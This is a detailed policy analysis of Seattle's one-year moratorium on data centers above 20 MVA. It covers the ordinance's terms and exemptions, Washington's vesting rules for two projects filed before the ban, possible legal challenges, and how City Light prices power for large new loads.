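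National opinion also made a moratorium politically easy. In the first half of March, before the Seattle proposals were public, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71 percent thought AI was "moving too fast" and 63 percent thought it unlikely to produce economic gains for everyone. Neither poll measured opinion in Seattle, where many people work for technology companies. But if local opinion was anything like the national figures, the campaign did not have to persuade many people. It showed officials how many people objected and gave them a specific measure to adopt.

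Without the emails, Seattle would probably still have adopted stricter electricity terms and ordered studies, because staff and councilmembers had already started on both. It might well have passed a moratorium too, since the idea was popular and nobody testified against it. The emails most likely sped up the moratorium, which mattered because developers could file for permits until the ban took effect. Digital Realty filed for its downtown building 11 days before the council voted.

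## What the moratorium bans and allows

The law that the council passed on June 9 bars companies from applying to build data centers above 20 MVA in Seattle for 365 days. Smaller ones can still go ahead, and existing ones can expand. KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026) incorrectly described a ban on "all creation or expansion of data centers within city limits," although it did give the 20 MVA threshold.

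### The findings

The Seattle City Council began Ordinance 127447 (formerly Council Bill 121214) with 13 findings, which are statements of fact and purpose that justify the law. Several list possible harms: data centers use a lot of power and water, can produce noise and heat, and may pollute the air if they burn fossil fuels. Together, new and expanded data centers may exceed the capacity of the city's infrastructure, require unplanned city spending and make Seattle's climate goals harder to meet. In other findings, the council acknowledges that Seattle's technology companies may rely on data centers and that the city wants to support the data needs of hospitals, schools and public safety agencies.

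The ordinance's findings describe nearly all of the harms as things that "may" or "can" happen, and they give no figures for power, water or cost. That is reasonable in a law meant to allow time for study, but it also means the ordinance is not evidence that large data centers would harm Seattle.

The strongest practical argument, in the ninth finding, is that the city should have its fees and mitigation measures in place before anyone files for a permit. Otherwise, a company that filed early could avoid land use rules the city adopted later.

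### What counts as a data center

Under the ordinance, a data center is a facility that meets three conditions:

- Its main use is to house and run computer and networking equipment and to store and process digital data.
- Its capacity is above 20 MVA.
- It generally needs uninterruptible power supplies and related infrastructure, such as cooling, backup power and batteries.

Almost any commercial data center meets the first and third conditions, so in practice whether a site meets the definition depends on its size. A site of exactly 20 MVA does not meet it.

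Councilmember Eddie Lin told the land use committee on May 20 that the sponsors had largely taken their 20-megawatt definition from a proposal in this year's state legislative session, according to the Seattle City Council transcript. He said it would be hard to work with the state and other cities if each used a different definition. He added that the city had needed something quickly, and that he expected the permanent rules to use different definitions. The council's staff also found the terms difficult. Eric McConaghy, standing in for the analyst responsible for the bill, compared the phrase "data center" to hearing that a neighbor has a dog, which could be almost any size.

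The ordinance has two gaps that could matter for projects close to the threshold. First, it does not specify how to measure capacity. Data centers often have duplicate electrical equipment so that they can keep running if one set fails. If a site never draws more than 12 MVA but has two sets of equipment that can each carry 12 MVA, it is unclear whether the city would count 12 or 24. Second, the ordinance has no rule for adding neighboring buildings together. A developer could propose two 19 MVA buildings side by side and argue that they are separate facilities. The city could argue that they are one facility, but no clear language in the law supports either reading.

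The definition will also outlast the moratorium, because the 365-day limit applies only to the ban. The definition amends the land use code and will remain there until the council changes it, as will a new requirement that applicants for land use permits state their project's electrical capacity in MVA. An application without that figure is incomplete, so a developer cannot secure the current rules without stating how large the project is.

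### Which projects can apply

The moratorium covers the filing, acceptance, processing and approval of permit applications in every zone of the city. It applies to new buildings, expansions and changes of use, such as turning a warehouse into a data center. It covers "accessory" uses as well as principal ones, so a developer cannot avoid it by making a large data center part of a bigger project. Two projects whose applications had already been filed are going ahead, even though the moratorium covers processing and approval.

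Existing sites have an exemption. A facility that was operating when the ordinance took effect on June 11 can apply to add up to 20 MVA, whether it was above or below the threshold to begin with. The rules produce these results:

| Proposal | Can the developer apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New 19 MVA site | Yes | It is below the threshold |
| New 25 MVA site | No | It is new and above the threshold |
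| Existing 15 MVA site adding 20 MVA | Yes | It was already operating and adds no more than 20 MVA |
| Existing 15 MVA site adding 21 MVA | No | It adds more than 20 MVA |
| 19 MVA site that opens during the moratorium, then adds 5 MVA | No | It would pass the threshold and was not operating on June 11 |

The existing 15 MVA site would grow to 35 MVA, making it larger than the new 25 MVA site the city would reject. This would make little sense if grid load were the only concern. The council reasoned that existing data centers serve hospitals, public agencies and businesses whose needs are growing. But the exemption applies to the facility regardless of who owns or uses it, so a company could buy a 1 MVA site, expand it to 21 MVA and rent all of the new space to an AI developer.

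The June 11 cutoff in the table's last case prevents a developer from opening a site just below the threshold and then using the exemption to double it.

Hoodline's *starbucks hq plans small server room as seattle slams brakes* (2026) reported on an application for a server room at Starbucks Center, the company's headquarters, and noted that observers would be watching whether it stays under 20 MVA. A small office server room should be far below that.

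A project that can still apply for a permit may face Seattle City Light's new electricity terms, which start at 10 MVA. The 19 MVA site would therefore pay the higher rates even though the moratorium wouldn't apply to it.

### How far existing data centers could grow

The exemption has an alarming theoretical maximum. If each of about 30 existing data centers added 20 MVA, the total would be:

30 × 20 MVA = 600 MVA

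At a power factor of 0.95 that is 570 MW, more than half of what City Light's customers use on average. Krieg reports in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers* that the journalist Adam Willems called this a "doomsday scenario." It is about one and a half times the 369 MW that the four companies had originally asked about, though Krieg wrote that it would be almost twice as much.

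The calculation depends on how many data centers Seattle has, and nobody seems sure of the number. Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck asked the council's staff for it on May 11, and they could not give a definite answer, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026). The Emerald found at least a dozen in the city on the website Data Center Map, plus 18 in one industrial park in Tukwila. KIRO 7 reported 59 for Seattle, apparently from the same website. The higher number may include suburbs, where the moratorium and its exemption do not apply.

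| Existing sites in Seattle | Source of the count | Theoretical expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | South Seattle Emerald | 240 MVA |
| 30 | Seattle City Council | 600 MVA |
| 59 | KIRO 7 | 1,180 MVA |

None of these totals is a forecast, since a few large expansions are plausible but 30 are not. The existing sites draw a little over 1 MW each on average, so a typical one would have to grow about sixteenfold to use its full allowance. Many occupy part of a downtown building and would have trouble fitting the extra servers, cooling and generators. Even the Tukwila sites, many of which have their own buildings, report maximum capacities that average only about 5 to 7 MW. City Light would also have to find the power, and any expansion of 10 MVA or more would fall under its new terms.

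The text does not expressly limit how often a site can expand. It exempts "an application" to add no more than 20 MVA at a facility that was operating on June 11. Read literally, this would let the owner of a site that had already grown from 15 to 35 MVA apply for another 20. The city could argue that "an additional 20" means 20 above the site's capacity on June 11, and GeekWire described the exemption as a single allowance for each site. The council probably intended this, and could have removed the doubt by stating that the 20 MVA is measured from the site's capacity on June 11.

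Proposals for new sites of roughly 50 to 120 MW prompted the campaign, and the moratorium still blocks such sites inside the city. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle therefore overstated the exemption's effect when he told Krieg that it "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish." But he has a point about the size of the allowance, since an extra 5 MVA would have let a typical existing site grow to several times its current size. That should be enough for the hospitals and emergency services that councilmembers wanted to protect.

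### The state law behind the moratorium

Washington law explicitly allows cities to pause development in this way. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023), a section of the state's growth management law, lets a city adopt a moratorium before holding a public hearing on it. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for local governments, lists the same section as the authority for interim zoning.

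The law sets four conditions:

- The city must hold a hearing within 60 days of adopting the moratorium.
- It must adopt findings of fact that justify the moratorium, either before the hearing or immediately after it.
- The moratorium can last up to six months, or up to a year if the city has a work plan for related studies.
- The city can renew it for six months at a time, but needs a new hearing and new findings before each renewal.

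Seattle's moratorium can last a year because the city has a work plan. The council's June 9 release mentioned a possible six-month extension, but the state law and the ordinance both allow "one or more" such extensions and set no maximum.

The rules for the emergency declaration, including its three-quarters vote, come from the city charter. The council also waived the public hearing that city code normally requires before a land use change.

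The third shortcut was an emergency exemption from the State Environmental Policy Act (SEPA), which requires governments to review the environmental effects of their decisions. The council used it on the grounds that the moratorium had to start too soon for a full review. The exemption covers only the moratorium, so a developer with a valid application still has to go through whatever environmental review the project requires.

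### What a court challenge would have to show

No company is known to have sued over the moratorium. Sundberg wrote in May that the industry might go to court, but thought higher electricity prices would be a likely target. Courts generally presume that an ordinance is valid, so a company that sued over the moratorium would have to prove it invalid.

A challenge would have little chance of showing that the city broke the state's rules for moratoriums, because the ordinance contains the findings, the work plan is attached, and the council held its hearing 36 days after the vote.

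The council's claim of an emergency is easier to challenge. In the finding on SEPA, the council wrote that an immediate moratorium was needed "to prevent an imminent threat to public health and safety." But the proposed projects were years from completion and could not yet make anyone ill. The city's best answer is that the threat came from the applications, because a company that filed in June could have gained the right to build under the old rules. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it has more to do with preserving the city's choices than with protecting health.

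Even a successful challenge to the emergency declaration might achieve little. Without the declaration, the ordinance would presumably have taken effect after the usual waiting period, so the challenge would mainly help a company that tried to file during those few weeks. A court could disrupt the moratorium more if it also rejected the SEPA exemption and required an environmental review.

A company could also argue that the ban is unreasonable or that it takes the value of private land without compensation. A one-year ban would probably survive that challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Renewing the ban repeatedly would be riskier. In *Biggers v. City of Bainbridge Island* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court struck down a series of moratoriums that had blocked shoreline permits for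 about three years. The justices in the majority did not agree on the reason, and the case involved a different state law, but the ruling suggests that using temporary bans in place of permanent rules is legally risky.

### From the April announcement to the June vote

The proposal became more precise and more lenient between April and June. When Lin, Debora Juarez and Council President Joy Hollingsworth announced it on April 30, the Seattle City Council described a 365-day ban on new data centers without giving a size threshold. The accompanying draft resolution defined data centers broadly enough to include small ones. A day later, the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026) gave a threshold of 10 MW.

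The final ordinance doubled the size threshold from 10 to 20 MW. This change affects only new sites in that range, because the five original proposals were all far larger.

On May 20 the land use committee discussed the bill without voting. Councilmember Dionne Foster asked whether its scope was right, and McConaghy replied that staff were still considering the size threshold. Hollingsworth said some people had been in touch about the bill and that the sponsors were "still working out" parts of it. Rinck said many of her earlier questions were unanswered, but she accepted this because the council was moving quickly and the pause would give it time to answer them.

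The committee approved an amended version on June 3, according to the Seattle City Council clerk's record. The exemption for existing sites was probably among the amendments, since the Guardian reported on it before the final vote. Krieg attributes the exemption to Lin and says it is in the resolution, but the binding text is in the ordinance. A resolution could not have created an exemption from the ban.

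The Center Square reported that about 30 people commented at the June 3 meeting, most of them worried about electricity and water. Lin's two main reasons for the bill were that the city might not be able to supply large data centers without raising other customers' rates, and that their demand could make it rely more on fossil fuels. Amazon told the outlet that it had no plans to build data centers within Seattle's city limits.

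The Center Square expected the final vote as soon as June 16, but the council held it a week earlier and passed the bill 9–0.

### What Resolution 32204 adds

Resolution 32204, Juarez's companion to the moratorium, directs the mayor's office and city departments to study how data centers affect the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, local jobs and public health, according to the Seattle City Council. It also calls for them to work together on the laws, budgets and policies that should follow.

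The draft that Sundberg described in May also stated that the council intended to create a separate electricity rate for large data centers, including those outside the city limits. The rate would therefore apply to a wider area than the moratorium, but it needed its own ordinance.

Councilmember Bob Kettle secured an amendment on June 9 that distinguished older data centers from the "hyperscale" ones that AI companies want, according to GeekWire. The amendment also added a subject to the study list: how much government, healthcare and education rely on existing data centers. Kettle told the council about a downtown data center that supports the city's first responders and heats about half a dozen nearby buildings. A data center's waste heat can have some value in a dense city because there are buildings close enough to use it.

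Juarez took a harder line as the vote approached. At the council's first discussion of the legislation, she said she guessed the council would not want businesses to think it was uninterested in AI. On June 9 she drew cheers by saying she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could. But as Krieg pointed out, Juarez was an appointee due to leave the council after the November election. The permanent rules will probably come to a vote without her.

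### The work plan and its deadlines

The work plan attached to the ordinance gives four city departments specific tasks and dates. The status of each in early December is as follows:

| Deadline | Responsible body | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | Seattle City Light | Electricity analysis and proposed rates | Done; the council adopted new terms in July |
| October 30, 2026 | Seattle Public Utilities | Water analysis and proposed rates | Unclear |
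| January 2027 | Department of Construction and Inspections | Zoning analysis and proposed legislation | Not yet due |
| February 1, 2027 | Office of Sustainability and Environment | Community benefits framework | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | City Council | Expected action on the zoning legislation | Not yet due |

The electricity task was the easiest to finish because City Light was already working on its policy before the moratorium. The South Seattle Emerald reported that the council approved the utility's strategic plan, including the new rate, on July 7. It is unclear whether Seattle Public Utilities delivered its water proposal by October 30.

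The zoning proposal matters most for what happens after the moratorium. The Department of Construction and Inspections must consider minimum distances between data centers, design standards and green building requirements. It must also treat large data centers differently from small, medium and shared ones. The department has to find standards that "avoid, minimize, or mitigate" the effects of data centers, which points toward regulation more than a complete ban. Lin described a similar goal in April, when he called for rules prohibiting very large data centers unless they were economically and environmentally sustainable.

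The community benefits framework is about what developers should give the city in return for permission to build. It must cover limits on noise and pollution, restrictions on fossil fuels for backup generators, labor standards, and independently verified public reporting of energy and water use. Developers might also contribute to affordable housing, daycare, transport, tree planting or systems that heat nearby buildings. The Office of Sustainability and Environment is supposed to consult unions, tribes, neighborhood groups, environmental organizations and the industry.

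How much the plan achieves will depend on whether it is binding. Jones told Sundberg that promising voluntary benefits in place of taxes or normal enforcement is part of the industry's "national data center playbook." In May, Sundberg described the plan as a framework for voluntary agreements. The final version also lets the city make some of the benefits a condition of a land use permit, where it has the legal authority, so the council may have strengthened this part before the vote. Jones also wanted a clearer explanation of how the council would use the feedback it received.

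The schedule is tight because the zoning proposal has to align with state law, which could change during the legislative session from January to April. The data center bill that Governor Bob Ferguson supports was not final in early December, so the council could adopt its rules in March and have to revise them a few weeks later.

Environmental review could also delay the permanent rules. The moratorium's SEPA exemption does not extend to them, and the city will find it harder to claim an emergency for legislation it has planned for months. SEPA can also make late changes difficult. Rinck told the committee on May 20 that SEPA constraints had kept two of her amendments to a housing bill from coming to a vote that day.

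### The July 15 hearing and the chances of an extension

On July 15, the council held the hearing that state law required. Nearly every speaker wanted the council to keep the restrictions, and some called for a permanent ban, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026). One said the city should ban data centers unless they pay for new renewable power and the grid improvements they need. Another wanted residents to help decide how much data center capacity the city needs. A speaker who opposed new sites in south Seattle and Tukwila warned that they could bring extra heat and pollution to people living nearby.

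KIRO 7 reported that the city was considering whether to renew the moratorium, adopt permanent regulations or prohibit new AI data centers altogether. The council had to hold the hearing even if it planned to let the moratorium lapse, so the hearing was not a step toward any of these three main options in particular. Renewing the moratorium would require another hearing.

The council is not known to have taken any formal step since then to extend the ban or make it permanent, and it has had no urgent reason to, because the moratorium runs until about June 11, 2027. If the council adopts zoning rules in March, it will do so nearly three months before the ban expires. If it misses that date, it can hold another hearing, adopt new findings and renew the ban for six months. If it neither adopts rules nor renews the ban, companies will again be able to apply to build large data centers under the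 existing zoning.

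## Projects filed before the moratorium

Two large data centers can go ahead despite the moratorium. Digital Realty wants to build a six-story one downtown, at 301 Virginia Street, and the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, is probably the developer of a nine-story one in SoDo. Together they would add nearly 100 MW to City Light's peak demand, according to a Seattle Times article that Krieg cites. Both rely on Washington's vesting rule, under which a city judges a sufficiently complete permit application by the law in force when the developer filed it.

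### How a project vests

In most states, a developer is safe from a change in the law only after getting a permit and spending substantial money in reliance on it. Washington protects developers earlier, when they apply. The process has four steps:

1. The developer files an application. State law gives the firmest protection to an application for a building permit, which requires detailed construction drawings.
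2. The city has 28 days to decide whether the application is complete. If it does not respond in time, the application counts as complete.
3. A complete application vests as of the day the developer filed it. If documents were missing, the date moves to the day the developer supplied them.
4. The city reviews the project under the land use rules of that date, even if the council has since changed them.

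"Complete" means the developer has submitted everything on the city's checklist. The design can still change, and the city can still ask for more information.

Large projects in Seattle usually need a Master Use Permit as well as a building permit. The Master Use Permit covers a building's use, size and environmental effects, and developers often apply for it before they pay for construction drawings. In *Erickson & Associates, Inc. v. McLerran* (1993), a developer argued that applying for a Master Use Permit was enough to fix the rules that applied to its project. The state Court of Appeals disagreed, and the state Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1994. Under the city code at the time, a project vested when the developer filed for a building permit or when the city approved the Master Use Permit. The code has also let projects in design review vest earlier, once the developer submitted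 a complete application for "early design guidance," the first stage of that review.

Whether a developer who filed before June 11 is exempt from the moratorium depends on what the developer filed and whether it was complete.

Vesting also freezes only some of the rules that a project faces:

| Type of rule | Does vesting freeze it? | Effect on the two projects |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, including permitted uses and height | Yes | They avoid the moratorium and the zoning rules due in 2027 |
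| Building and energy codes | Only after a complete building permit application | They may have to meet newer codes |
| Electricity rates and terms | No | They face City Light's new terms for large loads |
| Impact fees and taxes | No | They pay whatever applies when the bill is due |
| State and federal environmental law | Usually not | Later limits on generators, for example, could apply |

### Reasons for the rule and the rush to file

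The main argument for vesting is that it gives developers certainty. Designing a large building is expensive, and without a fixed date a city could stall an application it disliked until it had changed the law. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), the Washington Supreme Court also wanted to spare judges from working out when each developer had spent enough to deserve protection. The court thought the cost of preparing an application would discourage developers from filing for buildings they did not intend to build.

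One objection to the rule is that it rewards anyone who files as soon as a ban looks likely. On April 18, 54 days before the moratorium took effect, Wilson said publicly that the city was exploring one. The city received a plan for the SoDo area within two weeks of that statement. Miller (2026) noted at the time in *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area* that filing early could be a way to avoid a moratorium or prepare a legal case against one. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advised businesses to document their project timelines and their dealings with utilities, because moratoriums often exempt projects already in process.

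Washington lets a city adopt a moratorium before holding a hearing, partly to prevent a rush of project filings. Seattle could have acted in April, but it chose to announce the idea, draft a bill and take testimony first. That gave the public and the council time to discuss the bill, but also left time for developers to file.

The cost of applying is also a weaker safeguard when a developer can vest with an early design. Digital Realty did not own the Virginia Street site when it filed and had not worked out its power needs. Still, the timing does not prove that it filed because of the moratorium. A headline in the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan* (2026) called the proposal "also an old plan," which suggests that the idea predates the controversy.

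### Digital Realty's building at 301 Virginia Street

Digital Realty is a real estate investment trust based in Austin, Texas, with more than 300 data centers worldwide. It filed its plans on May 29, eleven days before the council vote. The company would demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store and build a data center on four floors, plus a lab, offices and shops, GeekWire reported. Cannonball Arts, a contemporary art and music venue, now occupies the building on a short lease.

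Clise Properties owns the whole block, according to *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (Daily Journal of Commerce, 2026). In June a Clise spokesperson said that Digital Realty was still studying whether the site suited its needs, and called this the start of "a very long process." In *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington*, Oladimeji (2026) expected demolition and construction to begin in 2027.

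Digital Realty told the Puget Sound Business Journal that the building would be "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center." In a network-dense data center, many telecommunications companies' cables meet, and customers pay for fast, direct connections to one another. This use is plausible because Digital Realty already runs one a few blocks away, in the Westin Building. But some companies renting space at the proposed building could still use it for AI.

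The company was still assessing the new building's power demand in June, and no separate figure for the building is public. The demand must be above 20 MVA, because the moratorium would not otherwise have been an obstacle. The Westin Building data center has a capacity of 13 MW, so the new one would be at least 50% larger.

Oladimeji gives the project's size as 58,000 square feet, which looks too small for the whole building. Even 20 MW would average about 345 watts per square foot across that space, including the offices and shops. The Westin Building averages about 32, although much of it is offices. The figure of 58,000 square feet may refer to the land or to a single floor.

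### How the city let it proceed

On June 4 a spokesperson for the Department of Construction and Inspections said that the project could proceed if its paperwork and permits were in place before the moratorium, according to KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026). Digital Realty had filed six days earlier, so it could hardly have had its permits by June 11. On the day of the vote, GeekWire still described the project's fate as unclear and likely to be decided by permitting officials and possibly the courts. By October both projects were going ahead. The city is not known to have published a ruling that explains why.

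The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) banned filing, processing and approving applications, with no exception for those the city already had. Read alone, it would stop any project still under review. But a city ordinance cannot override state vesting law, and the council did not amend the section of Seattle's code that covers vesting. The department most likely concluded that both applications had vested under that section.

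Digital Realty did not yet know its power needs in May, so it probably did not have full construction drawings. If its project vested, it more likely did so through design review or another early land use filing than through a building permit application. If the company had filed only an ordinary Master Use Permit application, the *Erickson* ruling suggests that the moratorium could have stopped the project. Opponents could raise this in court, but they would have to sue within 21 days of the city's final decision on the permit.

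Digital Realty might have a second way around the moratorium. The Daily Journal of Commerce described the May filing as a proposal to alter an existing underground data center on the same block. The moratorium allows existing facilities to expand by up to 20 MVA, so if that data center was operating on June 11, the company could argue that the project is an expansion. The city might reply that a new six-story building is not an expansion.

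### The nine-story building in SoDo

Much less is public about the second project. In late April the engineering firm PacLand filed a plan for a data center at 3625 First Avenue South for a client it did not name. Miller reported that the Carlyle Group had bought the 4.6-acre property for $22 million about five years earlier, had demolished a cold-storage facility there and had been offering the land as yard space. The plan showed three buildings of up to four stories, totaling 266,000 to 320,000 square feet, with a nominal value of $220 million.

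On June 22, the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size* (2026) named Carlyle as the company proposing the data center, whose planned size had nearly doubled. This is probably the nine-story SoDo building that Krieg describes, since the location and the increase in size fit.

It is unclear when Carlyle submitted the larger design, which the newspaper reported 11 days after the moratorium took effect. A developer can usually revise a vested project, but a big enough change can amount to a new application. If Carlyle submitted the larger design after June 11, the city would have had to decide that it was still the project PacLand filed in April.

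### How much demand escaped the moratorium

The two buildings' combined demand of nearly 100 MW is about two and a half times what Seattle's existing data centers use. The table rounds it to 100 MW and compares it with the inquiries that prompted the moratorium and with City Light's total load:

| Compared with | Demand | The two projects as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The original five inquiries | 369 MW | 27% |
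| The three still active in late May | 249 MW | 40% |
| The two of those three inside Seattle | 129–195 MW | 51–78% |
| City Light's average load | 1,100 MW | 9% |
| City Light's peak load | 2,000 MW | 5% |

The third row is the fairest test of the moratorium because it leaves out the Tukwila project. The three projects would have drawn about 54, 75 and 120 MW, but it is not clear which one was in Tukwila, so the two in SoDo could have totaled from 129 to 195 MW. The projects exempt from the moratorium would therefore use at least half as much power as the known ones it could block.

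The share could be even higher, because the Carlyle site may be one of those two SoDo inquiries. Carlyle could be planning to lease or sell it to Equinix or Prologis. If so, the moratorium would be holding back only one of the proposals that led to it. But the moratorium may also have discouraged developers who never approached the city, and nobody can measure that.

### What the city can still require

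Vesting does not guarantee a permit. The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections' *Analysis and Decision of the Director* listed two required approvals for a nine-story office and laboratory building at 112 5th Avenue North: design review and an environmental determination under SEPA.

A SEPA review begins with a checklist on which the developer describes the project's effects, including its energy use, noise and emissions. If the department then decides that significant harm is probable, the project needs an environmental impact statement, a detailed study that also compares alternatives. In its comments on an Amazon data center campus in Walla Walla County, the environmental law group Earthjustice cited a Washington court ruling to argue that the law can require this study even if harm is not inevitable.

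Data centers often avoid the full environmental study. The Washington Department of Ecology found no probable significant harm from a general order that allows up to 21 emergency diesel engines at data centers near Quincy, Malaga and East Wenatchee. At the maximum size allowed, 21 engines could produce nearly 70 MW, enough to back up a site on the scale of those in Seattle. But far more people live near Third and Virginia than near a typical Quincy data center, so the same finding would be harder to defend downtown.

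Even without a full study, the city can require a developer to reduce specific harms that the review identifies, such as by limiting the hours for testing generators or using quieter cooling equipment. These conditions must be reasonable and based on environmental policies the city has already adopted. To reject a project under SEPA, the city generally needs an impact statement that shows significant harm and a finding that reasonable measures would not fix it, so general opposition to AI would not be enough.

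Reusing waste heat is a realistic request. Digital Realty's data center in the Westin Building already helps warm Amazon's offices across the street, through a system set up with Clise, so the company would have trouble arguing that heat reuse is impractical at another Clise property nearby.

Design review gives the city less control over opponents' main concerns. It covers a building's appearance, bulk and relationship to the street, and the city cannot use it to reduce a data center's electricity consumption. A 2023 state law also limits design review to clear standards for the exterior and no more than one public meeting.

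The Virginia Street project might not need design review. The City of Seattle's draft bill *An ordinance relating to design review* would have temporarily exempted downtown projects with research laboratories, and Digital Realty's plans include a lab. It is unclear whether such an exemption covers this building. The draft would also have amended the vesting section of the code, so whether the building is exempt could affect when the project vested as well as how the city reviews it.

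### The October public meeting

In early October, the Department of Construction and Inspections scheduled a public meeting on 301 Virginia for later that month, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026). The article gives the date as "Tuesday Oct. 17," but October 17 was a Saturday. The meeting was almost certainly on the evening of Tuesday, October 20, because the article appeared late that morning and said readers could comment remotely at 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

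350 Seattle asked supporters to attend and call for a delay. Its organizers argue that while the city reviews the permits, they can still stop or slow both projects, or reduce the harm the projects do. Krieg reports that the department would consider whether the downtown building needed more environmental review. 350 Seattle is also trying to influence the city's permanent rules. On its *Data Center Resistance* page, it asks volunteers to help with organizing, research and policy before the moratorium ends.

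A delay could still affect Digital Realty's downtown project, although it would not bring a vested project back under the moratorium. The company had not committed to the site in June, and a long environmental study would add to its costs before it could start building. Carlyle has more reason to wait because it already owns its land in SoDo.

Some people downtown told KIRO 7 in June that they were fine with the project as long as it was environmentally friendly. As of early December, the department is not known to have decided whether to require an impact statement or approve the building. No similar public meeting on the SoDo project is known.

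## Who pays for the electricity

Digital Realty and Carlyle avoided the moratorium, but they will have to buy power on the terms City Light set for large data centers in July 2026. The utility wrote those terms to keep the cost of serving new data centers off other customers' bills. New data centers risk raising those bills, though in some circumstances a large new customer lowers them.

### How a new customer changes other people's bills

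City Light's customers eventually pay whatever the system costs. In the simplest case they all pay the same price per megawatt-hour, which equals the average cost:

Average cost before = C / E

Here C is the utility's total yearly cost and E is the number of megawatt-hours it sells. A new customer adds some cost, c, and some sales, e:

Average cost after = (C + c) / (E + e)

The average rises if c / e, the added cost per new megawatt-hour, is higher than the current average, C / E, and falls if it is lower. A utility with spare power plants and lightly used wires can serve a new customer cheaply, and that customer then helps pay for equipment the utility already has. A utility with no spare power has to buy more at today's prices.

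Take a utility about the size of City Light that sells 9 million MWh a year at a total cost of $1.08 billion, or $120 per MWh. A group of data centers then adds a constant load of 100 MW, which comes to 876,000 MWh a year. The costs are invented, and the table shows the result if serving the new load costs either $90 or $150 per MWh:

| | Serving the new load costs $90 per MWh | Serving the new load costs $150 per MWh |
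|---|---|---|
| Added cost per year | $79 million | $131 million |
| Average-cost pricing: everyone's price | $117.34 | $122.66 |
| Average-cost pricing: existing customers' yearly bills | $24 million lower | $24 million higher |
| Incremental-cost pricing: data centers' price | $90 | $150 |
| Incremental-cost pricing: existing customers' price | $120 | $120 |

In the expensive case, average-cost pricing raises existing bills by 2.2 percent. A typical Seattle home, which uses about 6.7 MWh annually, would pay roughly $18 more a year. Incremental-cost pricing prevents that increase by charging the data centers the full $131 million. In the cheap case, though, existing customers would pay less under average-cost pricing than under incremental-cost pricing.

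Real utilities usually charge large customers less per megawatt-hour than homes, partly because large customers need fewer neighborhood wires and transformers for the power they use. If the data centers in the expensive case paid $100 per megawatt-hour, the shortfall would grow to about $44 million and existing customers' bills would have to rise by about 4 percent.

### Why new power is expensive for Seattle

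Seattle is probably in the expensive case. In June 2025, City Light staff told the utility's advisory panel that conservation cost $40 to $50 per MWh, about the same as the utility's current costs, according to the Seattle City Light minutes. Conservation was the cheapest option available, and staff said it could not cover the expected growth in demand. Any other new supply would therefore cost more than what City Light already has. (These figures seem to cover power alone, while the $120 in the example also pays for wires, staff and billing.)

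State law also limits City Light's choice of power sources. The Center Square reports that new power will be costly because it has to come from solar, wind or other alternatives to cheaper fossil fuels. City Light would need more transmission lines to bring that power to Seattle, and staff warned the panel that Idaho Power had spent 20 years trying to build one such line.

Tacoma's city-owned utility had already reached a similar conclusion. In a resolution proposing a separate rate class for very large customers from January 2024, Tacoma Public Utilities wrote that it had little surplus capacity and that the extra power would cost far more than its existing rates.

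Federal rules would also keep City Light from buying more low-cost federal hydropower to run a large data center. The Bonneville Power Administration, which supplies about half of City Light's power, does not offer utilities its lowest rates for a "New Large Single Load." A customer qualifies as one if its load grows by 10 average megawatts or more within 12 months, according to Tacoma Power's rate schedule (2025). An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year.

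In April 2026 City Light gave the panel its estimate of how much other customers' rates would rise if everyone shared the cost of power for new large loads. According to the Seattle City Light slides, 100 average megawatts of new load would raise those rates by 7 percent in 2030, falling to 3 percent by 2045. The 2030 increase would be 36 percent for 500 average megawatts and 72 percent for 1,000. If the five data centers first proposed had averaged 258 MW, or 70 percent of their maximum demand, the same ratio would give an increase of about 18 percent in 2030.

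City Light labeled these figures "very rough," and the 7 percent looks high. City Light's operating budget for 2026 is about $1.3 billion, according to the City of Seattle. Seven percent of that is $91 million, or just over $100 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) that 100 average megawatts would use in a year. A large customer on ordinary rates would already pay about $100 per MWh, so the 7 percent would be right only if serving that customer cost about $200 per MWh. More likely, the estimate counts the full cost of the new power without subtracting what the data center would pay. If so, the true effect on other customers would be much smaller. The slides are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

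### If a data center closes early

A utility may have to spend money years before a data center opens, and the data center may then use less power than planned, close early or never open. Regulators call this spending a "stranded cost" if the utility cannot recover it from the data center. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examines how other states handle these costs when large projects do not go ahead.

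Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation and plans to recover the money from a data center over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, it leaves $45 million unpaid, before interest.

The contract to buy power could cost even more. City Light's long-term supply contracts are binding and often last 20 years, according to the Seattle City Light minutes from March. Suppose the utility has agreed to buy 876,000 MWh a year at $80 per MWh, the data centers close, and it can resell the power for only $50. It would lose about $26 million a year until the contract ended. If the market price rose above $80, the utility would make money instead. Staff told the panel that running short of power was a bigger risk than buying too much.

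City Light could automatically pass a loss of this kind on to other customers through its reserve fund, the Rate Stabilization Account. The utility proposed raising the fund's target from $100 million to $150 million and using the fund to absorb changes in retail sales and long-term power contracts as well as in wholesale trading. Under that proposal, City Light would add a 2 percent surcharge if the fund fell to $120 million and a 5 percent surcharge if it fell to $80 million. The fund can shrink quickly. During the 2023 drought, it would have fallen $30 million below zero if City Light had not transferred $60 million from its operating cash.

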